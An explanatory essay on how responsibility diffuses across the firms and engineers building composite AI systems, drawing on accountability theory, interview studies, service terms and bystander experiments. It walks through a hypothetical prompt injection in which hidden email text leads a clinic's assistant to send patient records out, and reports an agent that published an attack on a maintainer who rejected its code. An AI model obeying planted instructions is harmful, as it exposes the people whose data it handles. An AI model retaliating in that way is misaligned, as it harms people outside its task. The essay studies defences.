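# Diffusion of responsibility among engineering teams building composite AI systems

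## Composite AI systems and the meaning of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense that they must act when others could act too. Psychologists know it from experiments on bystanders at emergencies, but it may also occur among engineers. AI products create many opportunities for it because many of them are composite AI systems, which a firm assembles from a model, tools, data and application code made by different teams or firms. When such a product does harm, each contributor can name a precaution that somebody else could have taken. That is sometimes an excuse and sometimes a fair description of what happened, and telling which requires care because "responsibility" has several meanings.

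### The parts and who makes them

Four kinds of party matter most:

- The model provider trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are examples.
- The tool builder makes the connectors, frameworks or plug-ins through which a model reads data or acts.
- The integrator joins model and tools into an application.
- The deployer puts the finished application to use.

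*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. Model providers are therefore upstream of integrators, and integrators are upstream of deployers. The study started from 36 large model providers and used an automated search of public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to find relationships among about 9,700 organisations. This figure is rough, because it falls to 4,520 when organisations that appear only rarely are excluded, and the search misses private deals. The relationships form a network with loops rather than a single line. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

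Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a much smaller case. One firm builds a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. It buys a voice-recognition model from a second firm, so that doctors can dictate comments into the report, and supplies the combined product to a hospital. Three British regulators then have an interest in it, covering medical product safety, quality of care and personal data respectively. The parts also have parts of their own. An analysis Brown cites counted 97 Python modules underneath TensorFlow, a common machine-learning toolkit. Brown also warns that the company nearest the customer, perhaps a small business, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that reaches it from upstream.

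### A clinic's email assistant

A hypothetical clinic uses an AI assistant for its email. A large provider sells access to the model. Volunteers maintain the open-source connector that lets the assistant search the mailbox and send messages. A small software firm, the integrator, wrote the application that joins the model to the connector. The clinic, as the deployer, chose the settings, including which folders the assistant can read.

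An email arrives that looks like a query from an insurer. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to forward all recent test results to an outside address. As with any other email, the application pastes the text into a single prompt, after the integrator's own instructions, and passes the prompt to the model. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, then a request to send what the search found. The application hands both requests to the connector, which carries them out with the clinic's login. Patient records go to a stranger, even though every component has worked roughly as its maker designed it.

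Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent the older attack because database software can keep commands and data separate. A language model can't do this, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with any tool the model can call. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reports that data leaks have already happened in systems that connect models to tools in this way.

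Nobody in the example could have removed the flaw, then. But each party could have done something cheap about it.

| Party | Its part | A cheap precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | Publish how often the model follows instructions planted in emails, and explain how to mark outside text as data |
| Tool builder | The mail connector | Ship the connector so that it sends only to addresses on an approved list |
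| Integrator | The application | Write a fixed rule in ordinary code: no message to a new address leaves without a person's click |
| Deployer | The settings | Keep test results out of the folders that the assistant can read |

Any one of the approved list, the click and the folder setting would have stopped this leak. They are fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and David C recommends such limits ahead of attempts to filter out malicious text. The provider's figures would not have stopped the leak, but the other three parties would have learned from them that they needed a safeguard. The same advice includes marking outside text as data, which the provider would explain, but only as a way to make an attack harder. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between two programmers that a model should have no more privileges than a party while it is processing that party's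 text. A stranger who writes to the clinic cannot open its test results, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not be able to either.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapted to AI. In the clinic, who is responsible depends on which sense is used.

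Causal responsibility is the widest. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For the leak, the set includes the planted sentence, a model that follows such sentences, a connector that can send data anywhere, an application with no approval step and a folder full of test results. Without any one of these, the records would not have leaked. By this test, all four parties and the attacker are causes. Porter and colleagues intentionally leave the causes unranked so that investigators can discuss them without everybody in the room hearing an accusation.

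A person is responsible for a task when their role requires it of them. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning tasks sensibly. The task should be clear and suited to the context, the person must be able to do it with the support they have, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Telling the clinic's receptionist to watch for hidden instructions in white text would not meet these criteria, because the receptionist could not do it. The integrator, however, may well have had a suitable task in writing. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, the host application must obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The same text states that the protocol cannot enforce this, and it only recommends that implementers build the consent step. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*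 describes the protocol as the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools, and reports that the July 2026 revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An integrator can therefore have a task in writing that none of its engineers has been assigned.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is only providing information. They need not be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose any, yet they still secure redress for people. The integrator is being transparent if it publishes a frank account of the leak on its website,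 but it is accountable only if it owes that account to someone who can question it and whose judgement may have consequences. A data-protection regulator might be such a forum for the clinic, while the volunteers behind the connector may have none beyond the opinion of other programmers.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. In common-law countries, a patient would usually sue in negligence, and would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A contract between the clinic and the integrator would rarely help the patient, who is not a party to it. Some law also imposes strict liability, under which a defendant must pay even without being at fault, and so may be liable while deserving no blame.

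Blame is a judgement of fault. According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame if they were a cause of the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of each other. An office manager who accepted the assistant's default settings was a cause of the leak and could have chosen differently, but probably could not have foreseen it. An engineer at the integrator who had read about prompt injection and released the application without an approval step is more open to blame.

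### Many hands and four barriers

With four organisations and perhaps dozens of people involved, even a careful investigator may struggle to say who was responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual answers were to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and argued instead for asking whether each person's conduct contributed to the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

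Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that whether an investigator can identify who was responsible depends largely on how the outcome is described. No particular person caused "the environmental harm from an oil spill", but someone skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Likewise, many people contributed to "the leak of patient records", but only a few, all at one firm, contributed to "no approval step on outgoing mail". Thompson faults the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to describe failures this specifically. Its report described failures to pass on information and analysis without identifying who had failed, so a reader who wanted to redesign the offices concerned could not tell which ones were at fault.

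Thompson accepts that even after an investigator has given every individual their share of the blame, the harm is often larger than all the faults added together. If no one is responsible, or everyone is, then no one is likely to do anything about it. The 2014 article therefore proposes that organisations appoint particular people to oversee the structure and change it, so that if harm occurs again, everybody knows whose job it was. Thompson notes that this involves more people, though their duties are better defined. The argument rests on three disasters and the official inquiries into them, and does not compare organisations with and without such overseers.

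In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, as the first of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised all four for machine learning.

Cooper and colleagues argue that the problem of many hands gets worse because developers now reuse whole models as well as code, and each model is already the work of many people. A model's maker designs it for general use, and another developer applies it to a specific task. Harm can arise from a mismatch between the design and the task, and it is then hard to say whether the maker should have stated the model's limits or the other developer should have checked them. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

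"Bugs" were the second barrier. Programmers in the 1990s could dismiss errors as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this more plausible, since a statistical model always has some error rate. If a skin-cancer detector is right 94% of the time, its developers can describe any missed tumour as an expected error. In the clinic's case, developers could truthfully say that models sometimes follow planted text, but that does not explain why mail could leave without anyone clicking to send it. Once better tools or norms exist, a bug that used to count as unavoidable counts as sloppy work.

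A third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. "The AI sent the records" correctly identifies a cause, just as "the bullet killed him" does, but the model has no intentions and cannot answer for anything. Cooper and colleagues point out that a firm can alternate between this excuse and the previous one. If critics reject "the system performed within its guaranteed error rate", the firm can call the failure a bug, and if they reject that, it can return to the error rate.

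The last is ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms that users click through, and some refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. In a newer variant, firms blame users for misusing the product. The clinic might find a clause in the integrator's terms that makes customers responsible for checking everything the assistant does.

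Cooper and colleagues offer one reason to think the barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists took it as their job to develop training methods that correct for biased data, when they could have dismissed discriminatory predictions as a bug or as something built into machine learning.

### Why nobody acted

The four barriers mostly concern what happens after something goes wrong, when somebody ought to answer for it. Diffusion of responsibility occurs earlier, while there is still time to add the approval step, and it is only one of the reasons why nobody might add it.

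Suppose an engineer at the integrator notices that the assistant can send mail to anyone. She is uneasy, but she assumes that the provider has trained the model to resist planted instructions or that the clinic's IT contractor will restrict the mailbox, so she moves on to the next ticket. This is diffusion of responsibility, because she would have acted if she had thought she was the only one who could.

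Now suppose her managers know that the approval step is missing. They leave it out because customers dislike extra clicks, and they ask a lawyer to draft the clause about checking everything. This is deliberate blame-shifting. The managers have decided who will bear the consequences, whereas in diffusion of responsibility people feel less duty to act because others are present. Porter and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which firms hide behind the complexity and independence of the AI system to escape sanction.

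Sometimes a responsibility can also be missing altogether. The volunteers wrote a general mail connector and made no promises about it. The provider has never heard of the clinic. Perhaps the integrator's contract covers the application, the clinic's policies cover its staff, and no contract, job description or law covers a model that has access to test results and reads a stranger's email. Even a conscientious person could then review all their duties without finding one that applies.

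After the leak, the three cases look much the same because everyone involved can say the precaution was someone else's job. Researchers who interview AI engineers hear remarks of this kind, but they cannot tell from the remark alone which case it comes from. What people knew and wrote down beforehand is better evidence. The difference also matters in practice, since reminding the engineer would not change the managers' clause, and a lawsuit cannot easily enforce a duty that nobody had.

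Three explanations of inaction follow from this, each with its own remedy:

- People wait for others to act. If so, the remedy is a named owner, one identified person who has the task and knows that nobody else does.
- No team sees the whole system. The engineer may be diligent and still miss a danger that exists only once model, connector and mailbox come together. Naming her as owner would not help unless she also got the information, and the authority to act on it.
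- Leaving the risk to others pays. The integrator saves the cost of the approval step and the patients bear the harm. In that case somebody has to change the incentives, through liability, contracts or regulation.

More than one of these can hold in the same firm. Each remedy is an allocation scheme, meaning a rule, practice or law that determines who must do what about a risk. Such schemes are easy to write down, but it is harder to tell which of them change what engineers do before a leak and which only determine who is held responsible for it afterwards.

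## How each party in the chain passes responsibility on

Engineers who make parts of AI systems tend to agree that the systems can do harm, but think preventing it is somebody else's job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI about which harms they felt able and obliged to address. They consistently acknowledged harms, but almost always saw dealing with them as work for people outside their own team.

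The sample was varied but small. It included employees of eight companies, from startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They came from four continents, and all but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviews can show what engineers say, but not how often they say it or what they do afterwards. The study also came out two months before ChatGPT, so it predates assistants like the clinic's.

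### From the top of the chain to the bottom

The interviewees believed they had more control over a system's effects the closer they worked to a specific use. An academic researcher near the top of the chain had developed a general procedure for optimising machine-learning models, and liked that its uses were "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any of them worried him, he mentioned only the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another interviewee compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe. If a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, there seemed to be no way to stop it, "because I didn't make the gun". Widder and Nafus object that a better optimisation procedure also makes harmful uses work better, so the researcher contributes something to them.

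An engineer in the middle of the chain had built machine translation demos by combining an open-source framework with ready-made models. He passed responsibility in both directions. His team had not written the framework, so they were "not taking the full responsibility" for it. He left biased translations to the next engineer, who he thought would know what bias was, and he placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. People who looked at his demos cared about speed and accuracy, and he did not believe anyone would try to prove the output was biased. He said little about having chosen the framework, which he could have vetted first.

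Harms are easier to see at the bottom of the chain, closest to the users. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for defence clients worried that flaws in the code would make the firm look bad. But he was relieved that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and users, and his firm was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations altogether. He also distrusted Facebook, which owned the headset platform his product ran on, and described relying on it as building on sand. However, his firm vetted its customers, which people further up the chain felt unable to do.

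To Widder and Nafus, these remarks felt like statements of fact rather than attempts to escape blame. The translation engineer had begun by apologising that the project was too simple to offer much to research on ethics. This suggests that most of the interviewees were not knowingly shifting blame, though it is only the researchers' impression.

### What kept harms out of sight

Since the 1970s, programmers have split large systems into modules that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, argues that this also splits up the knowledge people need to answer ethical questions. Someone who uses a ready-made dataset may not know whether it is biased, and someone who releases a model may not know what customers will do with it. This makes it harder for them to feel responsible for finding out.

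Divided labour had a similar effect inside firms. One engineer said that nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI, and that he had no time for it in his week. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessment. A researcher who talked to customers thought it might be useful to fill it in himself, but said that was not his role. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he or she could not judge the limits of the images. An engineer on a body scanner was confused when an ethics form asked about the wider business, because answering seemed to exceed his authority.

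Ethics paperwork also had low status. Teams gave it to contractors, partly because any item on the form could take unexpectedly long. One woman felt stuck with release tasks that nobody else wanted.

An interviewee who worked on a machine-learning framework knew his current clients and believed none of them did harmful things, but he expected to lose track of users once a public release brought in perhaps 10,000 more. He regretted this, but others treated growth as a reason to leave ethics alone. One said the company was too focused on adding users for ethical AI to be a big concern, and another feared that raising the subject with every customer would drive some away.

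Engineers did attend to some harms, mainly statistical bias and privacy violations. Scandals and regulation had made both familiar, and engineers could turn both into defined tasks. Nearly half of the interviewees mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. But one military AI researcher worried more about measurable bias in a weapon than about how its users would choose whom to target.

### What brought harms back into view

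The same people thought about harm more readily as employees with a reputation to protect, or as friends and colleagues. One company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its framework unethically. An engineer there said that owners act because public perception of a firm's morals affects its profits. Others saw responsible AI as a way to win sales.

Contact with users helped too. One company offered its framework both as open-source code and as a download that required an email address. An engineer preferred the download because the team then knew who its users were and could write to them. The body-scanner team held sessions to imagine how the product might give someone a bad experience. They also scanned their own bodies and told each other how it felt. The engineer credited this to the group's good relations rather than anything the company did.

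Questions from friends could be harder to deflect than a form. An interviewee who worked on a general-purpose framework recalled being asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones. He wondered how much he was involved, but felt he could not deny being involved, because militaries do use AI for that.

One engineer's team went as far as obstructing a client's project, which would have tracked the movements of garment workers. When the engineer inspected the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who had looked at the footage. The case fits more than one explanation of why people usually don't act. She had information that her colleagues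 lacked, and she may also have felt that nobody else would act on it.

### Three proposals

Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward, depending on how much of modular development one wants to keep:

- **Define duties within the modules.** Each team would add what it knows to a model card, a document describing a model's limits, which would travel with the model from firm to firm. A manager would decide which parts belong to engineers and which to sales, design or legal staff. This is the easiest to introduce, but harms that don't fit anyone's module are left to regulators and journalists.
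- **Strengthen the links between modules.** Customers would routinely ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether data labellers earned an appropriate wage, and contracts would back this up. Engineers could also make misuse harder. One team had removed tools that made it too easy to turn a face detector into a system that recognises particular people. Anybody could still build such a system, but with more effort.
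- **Give up modular development.** Engineers would build each system with the people it affects. Widder and Nafus cite a project in North Carolina that produced a patient intake form after 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers and six months of less frequent ones. This is slow, and it is unclear how such a project should treat the general-purpose tools it still needs.

They did not test any of these. The interviews make each one plausible but include no comparison of teams that worked in these ways with teams that did not.

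### What contracts disclaim and accept

Companies also assign responsibility in writing, mostly to the next party downstream. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, cover businesses that build on its models and people who use ChatGPT, so OpenAI appears in them as both model provider and deployer. An example from a tool builder is OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its developers release it under the MIT licence, a short standard text that Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, read as disclaiming all liability.

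| Party | What it disclaims | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model provider | Any warranty that outputs are accurate; responsibility for third parties' features; damages above the customer's last 12 months of fees | Defending customers, and paying judgments, when someone claims that their authorised use infringes intellectual property |
| OpenAI, model provider | Responsibility for customised chatbots, which falls on whoever builds them | Similar intellectual-property claims, unless the customer disabled or ignored safety features, among other exceptions |
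| OpenClaw, tool builder | All liability | No liability; anyone may use the code |
| OpenAI, deployer of ChatGPT | Responsibility for what its agents do on a user's behalf; third-party apps, which people use at their own risk | By implication, responsibility for data sent to apps that it owns |

The two model providers accept only one substantial risk, and their promises cover less of it for a composite system, which by definition combines a model with other technology. Anthropic promises to defend customers, except to the extent that a claim arises from combining its model with other people's technology. OpenAI excludes cases in which the customer combined the output with products from elsewhere. Neither promise would matter in the clinic's case, since the leak concerned medical records.

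The cap on damages could leave the integrator bearing most of a loss. If it had paid Anthropic $30,000 in the past year and the leak cost it $1 million, it could recover at most $30,000 under the terms. The terms also exclude some kinds of loss altogether, including lost business and lost data. The cap protects both sides and applies only as far as the law permits. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of a site that tracks companies' terms, dates OpenAI's clause on agents to 30 September 2026. ConductAtlas also records that OpenAI's business agreement excludes indirect damages for both parties.

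There is a reasonable case for passing on some responsibility. Anthropic requires customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose and when a person should review them. A customer who knows that the outputs will go into a patient's file can judge this better than a provider that doesn't know about the clinic. The terms also clearly assign this responsibility to the customer rather than diffusing it.

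Passing responsibility on becomes a problem when it reaches someone who can't carry it out. OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users not to enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. The clinic's receptionist could read both documents without learning that the connector can send mail to strangers. OpenAI has more power over the apps than the user does, because it keeps the right to review or remove them, but it has less formal responsibility for them, because it accepts no obligation to do so.

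However, terms like these are weak evidence of how engineers behave. A disclaimer shows that a company wants someone else to bear a loss, and it has an obvious financial motive, but its staff may still work hard to prevent the loss.

### A harm that crosses four organisations

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how responsibility can be lost even when every firm is trying to improve its own product. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses one firm's software to transcribe doctors' dictation and another firm's model to predict which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An electronic records platform connects the two.

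The dictation firm releases an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model receives slightly wrong records and misjudges the risk in some hospitals, so doctors respond too slowly to some very ill patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker may not know that the dictation firm exists, and the firm may be unaware that its update caused any trouble.

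Hopkins and colleagues call this diffused responsibility, meaning that no single organisation is fully accountable for the outcome. This is closer to the problem of many hands than to the psychological effect, because nobody in the example has to feel less duty to act. Each firm can plausibly blame another's part, and a harmed patient may go from one support desk to the next. A hospital that switches to a different sepsis model gains little if the new one relies on the same dictation software.

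Hopkins and colleagues think a single company that owned the whole chain could coordinate a repair more easily, but they expect it would have little reason to admit fault or pay compensation, and that its customers would find it harder to leave. An independent records platform might at least notice when an upstream update caused harm downstream. This reasoning is based on a hypothetical case and does not show how often real chains fail in this way.

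### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that under some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable. They combined 15 published papers with 27 interviews from their own earlier project, 13 with technical staff, seven with legal experts and seven with people who work on AI's social side.

An interview study distinguishes diffusion within an organisation, where teams and levels of management share responsibility so that no particular person answers for an outcome, from diffusion between organisations, which arises in supply chains and outsourcing. The first came up in 23 interview passages and the second in 24, though these numbers count passages rather than people. One machine-learning engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker blaming a supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." A manager can settle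 a dispute between two teams in one firm, but two firms have no common manager to do so.

To illustrate the claim, Nguyen and colleagues applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw and to an incident from February 2026. The incident involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh explaining that a surge of poor AI-generated contributions had led the project to require a human who understands each change. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a note on Shambaugh's post of the same name, recounts that an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun then proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

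Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability in the case of OpenClaw, which had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner. Only a licence disclaiming liability connected its developers to the model providers, the plug-in authors and the people running agents. Nobody could turn an agent off centrally. The agent's operator had not come forward, so the agent was the only visible actor.

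The score of 17 probably overstates the case. Some of the questions, such as whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, would get the same answer for any current AI system. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system.

Shambaugh's later post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, makes the claim look even weaker. The operator came forward anonymously after six days (Nguyen and colleagues put the delay at over a week). The operator described the agent as a social experiment, had given it its own accounts and had told it to blog frequently. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between several providers' models, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

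The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. In the first two cases, a person set up the agent and could have stopped it, but left it running for six days after the post appeared. In the third, a person wrote the attack. The person was unnamed in all three cases, and would have been named if code-hosting sites required the operators of agents to register.

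Nguyen and colleagues define accountability as impossible only while the current arrangement lasts, and they rank the conditions that block it by how hard they are to change. Clear allocation of duties and better tracking may fix diffusion within an organisation. Most other conditions would need new rules, liability regimes or incentives, which are possible in principle but contested. The hardest cases are demands that the AI system itself answer for harm, which cannot succeed because software does not experience punishment or remorse. Even then, a law could make a human liable regardless of fault or restrict where people may deploy such systems, so "unachievable" is too strong a word for the accountability of the people involved.

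Effort produced some accountability even under the existing arrangement. The operator gave an explanation, readers judged it, and the agent's account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh had also found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. By Bovens's definition, this accountability was weak because the operator decided how much to explain and remained safe from serious consequences.

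### The strike on a school in Minab

In a much graver case, the model provider, integrator and deployer have all said very little. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a partisan newsletter relaying a Bloomberg investigation (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

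US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that analyses satellite, drone and other intelligence data to identify potential targets. Citing Reuters, Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's more recent emphasis on protecting civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

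The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike but has not published its findings. Lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that they were still unreleased on 26 November. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. The same article describes tighter targeting procedures at US Central Command, including wider use of AI to verify intelligence.

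Everything else about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unreleased review. They said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Some headlines went further. The French site Developpez.com named Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike in its title, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but the article lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing factors.

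These statements are compatible. Software can work as its makers intended while people trust it too much, and a human can make the final decision based on an old photograph. Without the findings, nobody outside the investigation can establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed what people had entered, whether Claude processed any of the information, or whose job it was to check that the images were current.

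## The view that people wait for others to act

If the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed were waiting for others to act, their inaction doesn't imply that they were careless or that their firms were cynical. The remedy would also be simple. At the firm that wrote the clinic's email assistant, a manager would make one engineer responsible for the approval step and tell the whole team. The evidence for this view is extensive, but most of it comes from studies of strangers, and engineers differ from them in several ways.

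### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The New York Times reported that at least 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police, but Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, note that it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to raise the alarm. Commentators at the time blamed moral decay and city life for the neighbours' reported inaction. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause, and designed an experiment to test this.

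Students at New York University took part one at a time. Each sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of college life through headphones and a microphone. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. All the voices except the student's were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people could too. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room, for up to six minutes.

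The main comparison involved 52 women:

| Others who seemed to be listening | Students | Responded by the end of the fit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the participants who thought they alone could hear the seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could also hear it. No participant who had waited three minutes without reporting it ever did so.

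The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still undecided about helping, torn between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of overreacting or ruining the experiment. Tests of alienation, social responsibility and other traits did not predict who would be quick to help. This is a good reason to change people's situation before trying to improve their characters.

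Students who thought others were listening said afterwards that it had made no difference to them, although as a group they were clearly slower to act. Engineers may be equally unaware of the effect. If so, interviews will tend to understate it, because people will give other reasons for having done nothing.

The victim cares less about any one listener than about whether somebody comes. Let P be the chance that one listener, who believes she is one of n, has helped by a certain time. If the listeners decide independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − P)^n, so the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the end of the fit this gives:

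- one listener: 85%
- two listeners: 1 − 0.38² = 86%
- five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

The extra listeners almost exactly make up for each one's greater reluctance, but the victim waits longer for help. By 45 seconds, a single listener had about a 50% chance of having helped, whereas none of the students who thought they were one of five had helped. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) points out that these group figures are extrapolations, because each session had only one real participant.

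The experiment is therefore better evidence that sharing responsibility delays people than that it stops them from helping at all. Delay could still be serious for the clinic. If three teams each plan to raise the missing approval step later, an attacker's email may arrive before any of them does.

### Other reasons for holding back

Darley and Latané suggested that a listener might feel less obliged to help, expect less of the blame, or assume someone else had already responded. These are all versions of diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists distinguish from several other reasons people in groups fail to act.

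Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people who are privately worried see that everyone else seems calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. Five engineers in a release meeting might each think the assistant has too much access to the mailbox, but take the others' silence to mean that the access is fine. The seizure experiment ruled this out because no student could observe another's reaction.

Fear of embarrassment is also distinct from waiting for others to act. An engineer may be sure that the approval step is needed and that nobody else will add it, but keep quiet because she is new and might look foolish. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own, especially when nobody can tell who did what. If four people review the same code and each skims it, all four have accepted the job but done it badly.

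Naming an owner helps with some of these problems more than others. The owner knows the approval step is hers, and her role lets her ask questions that might otherwise seem naive. If she does the review alone, a poor review can be traced to her. But when her colleagues seem calm in a meeting, she may still wrongly conclude that they have no doubts. To prevent this, they would need to state their doubts before hearing anyone else's.

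In *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, Schwartz and Gottlieb tried to separate the causes of bystanders' failure to help. They exposed 72 male Israeli students to a violent crime during a bogus discussion. One group believed they were the only witnesses. The other students believed there were other bystanders, but differed in whether they knew those bystanders had failed to react and whether those bystanders would know what the student did. Diffusion of responsibility independently reduced helping.

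Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) doubt that bystanders make much of a judgement about responsibility. In their account, the presence of others increases personal distress, and some people avoid the situation or freeze by reflex, depending on their personality. A reflex probably doesn't explain inaction by an engineer who has had three weeks to think about a mail connector. If this account explains most of the laboratory results, those results are weaker evidence about engineers.

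### How large the effect is, and when it fades

Many experiments have found this effect. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from over 7,700 participants and found an overall effect of g = −0.35. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect.

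The bystander effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping risked physical harm. One likely reason is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing or people present only virtually.

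In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, having another person present reduced helping much less when the situation was more dangerous. Participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had another person with them. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with another person went to help.

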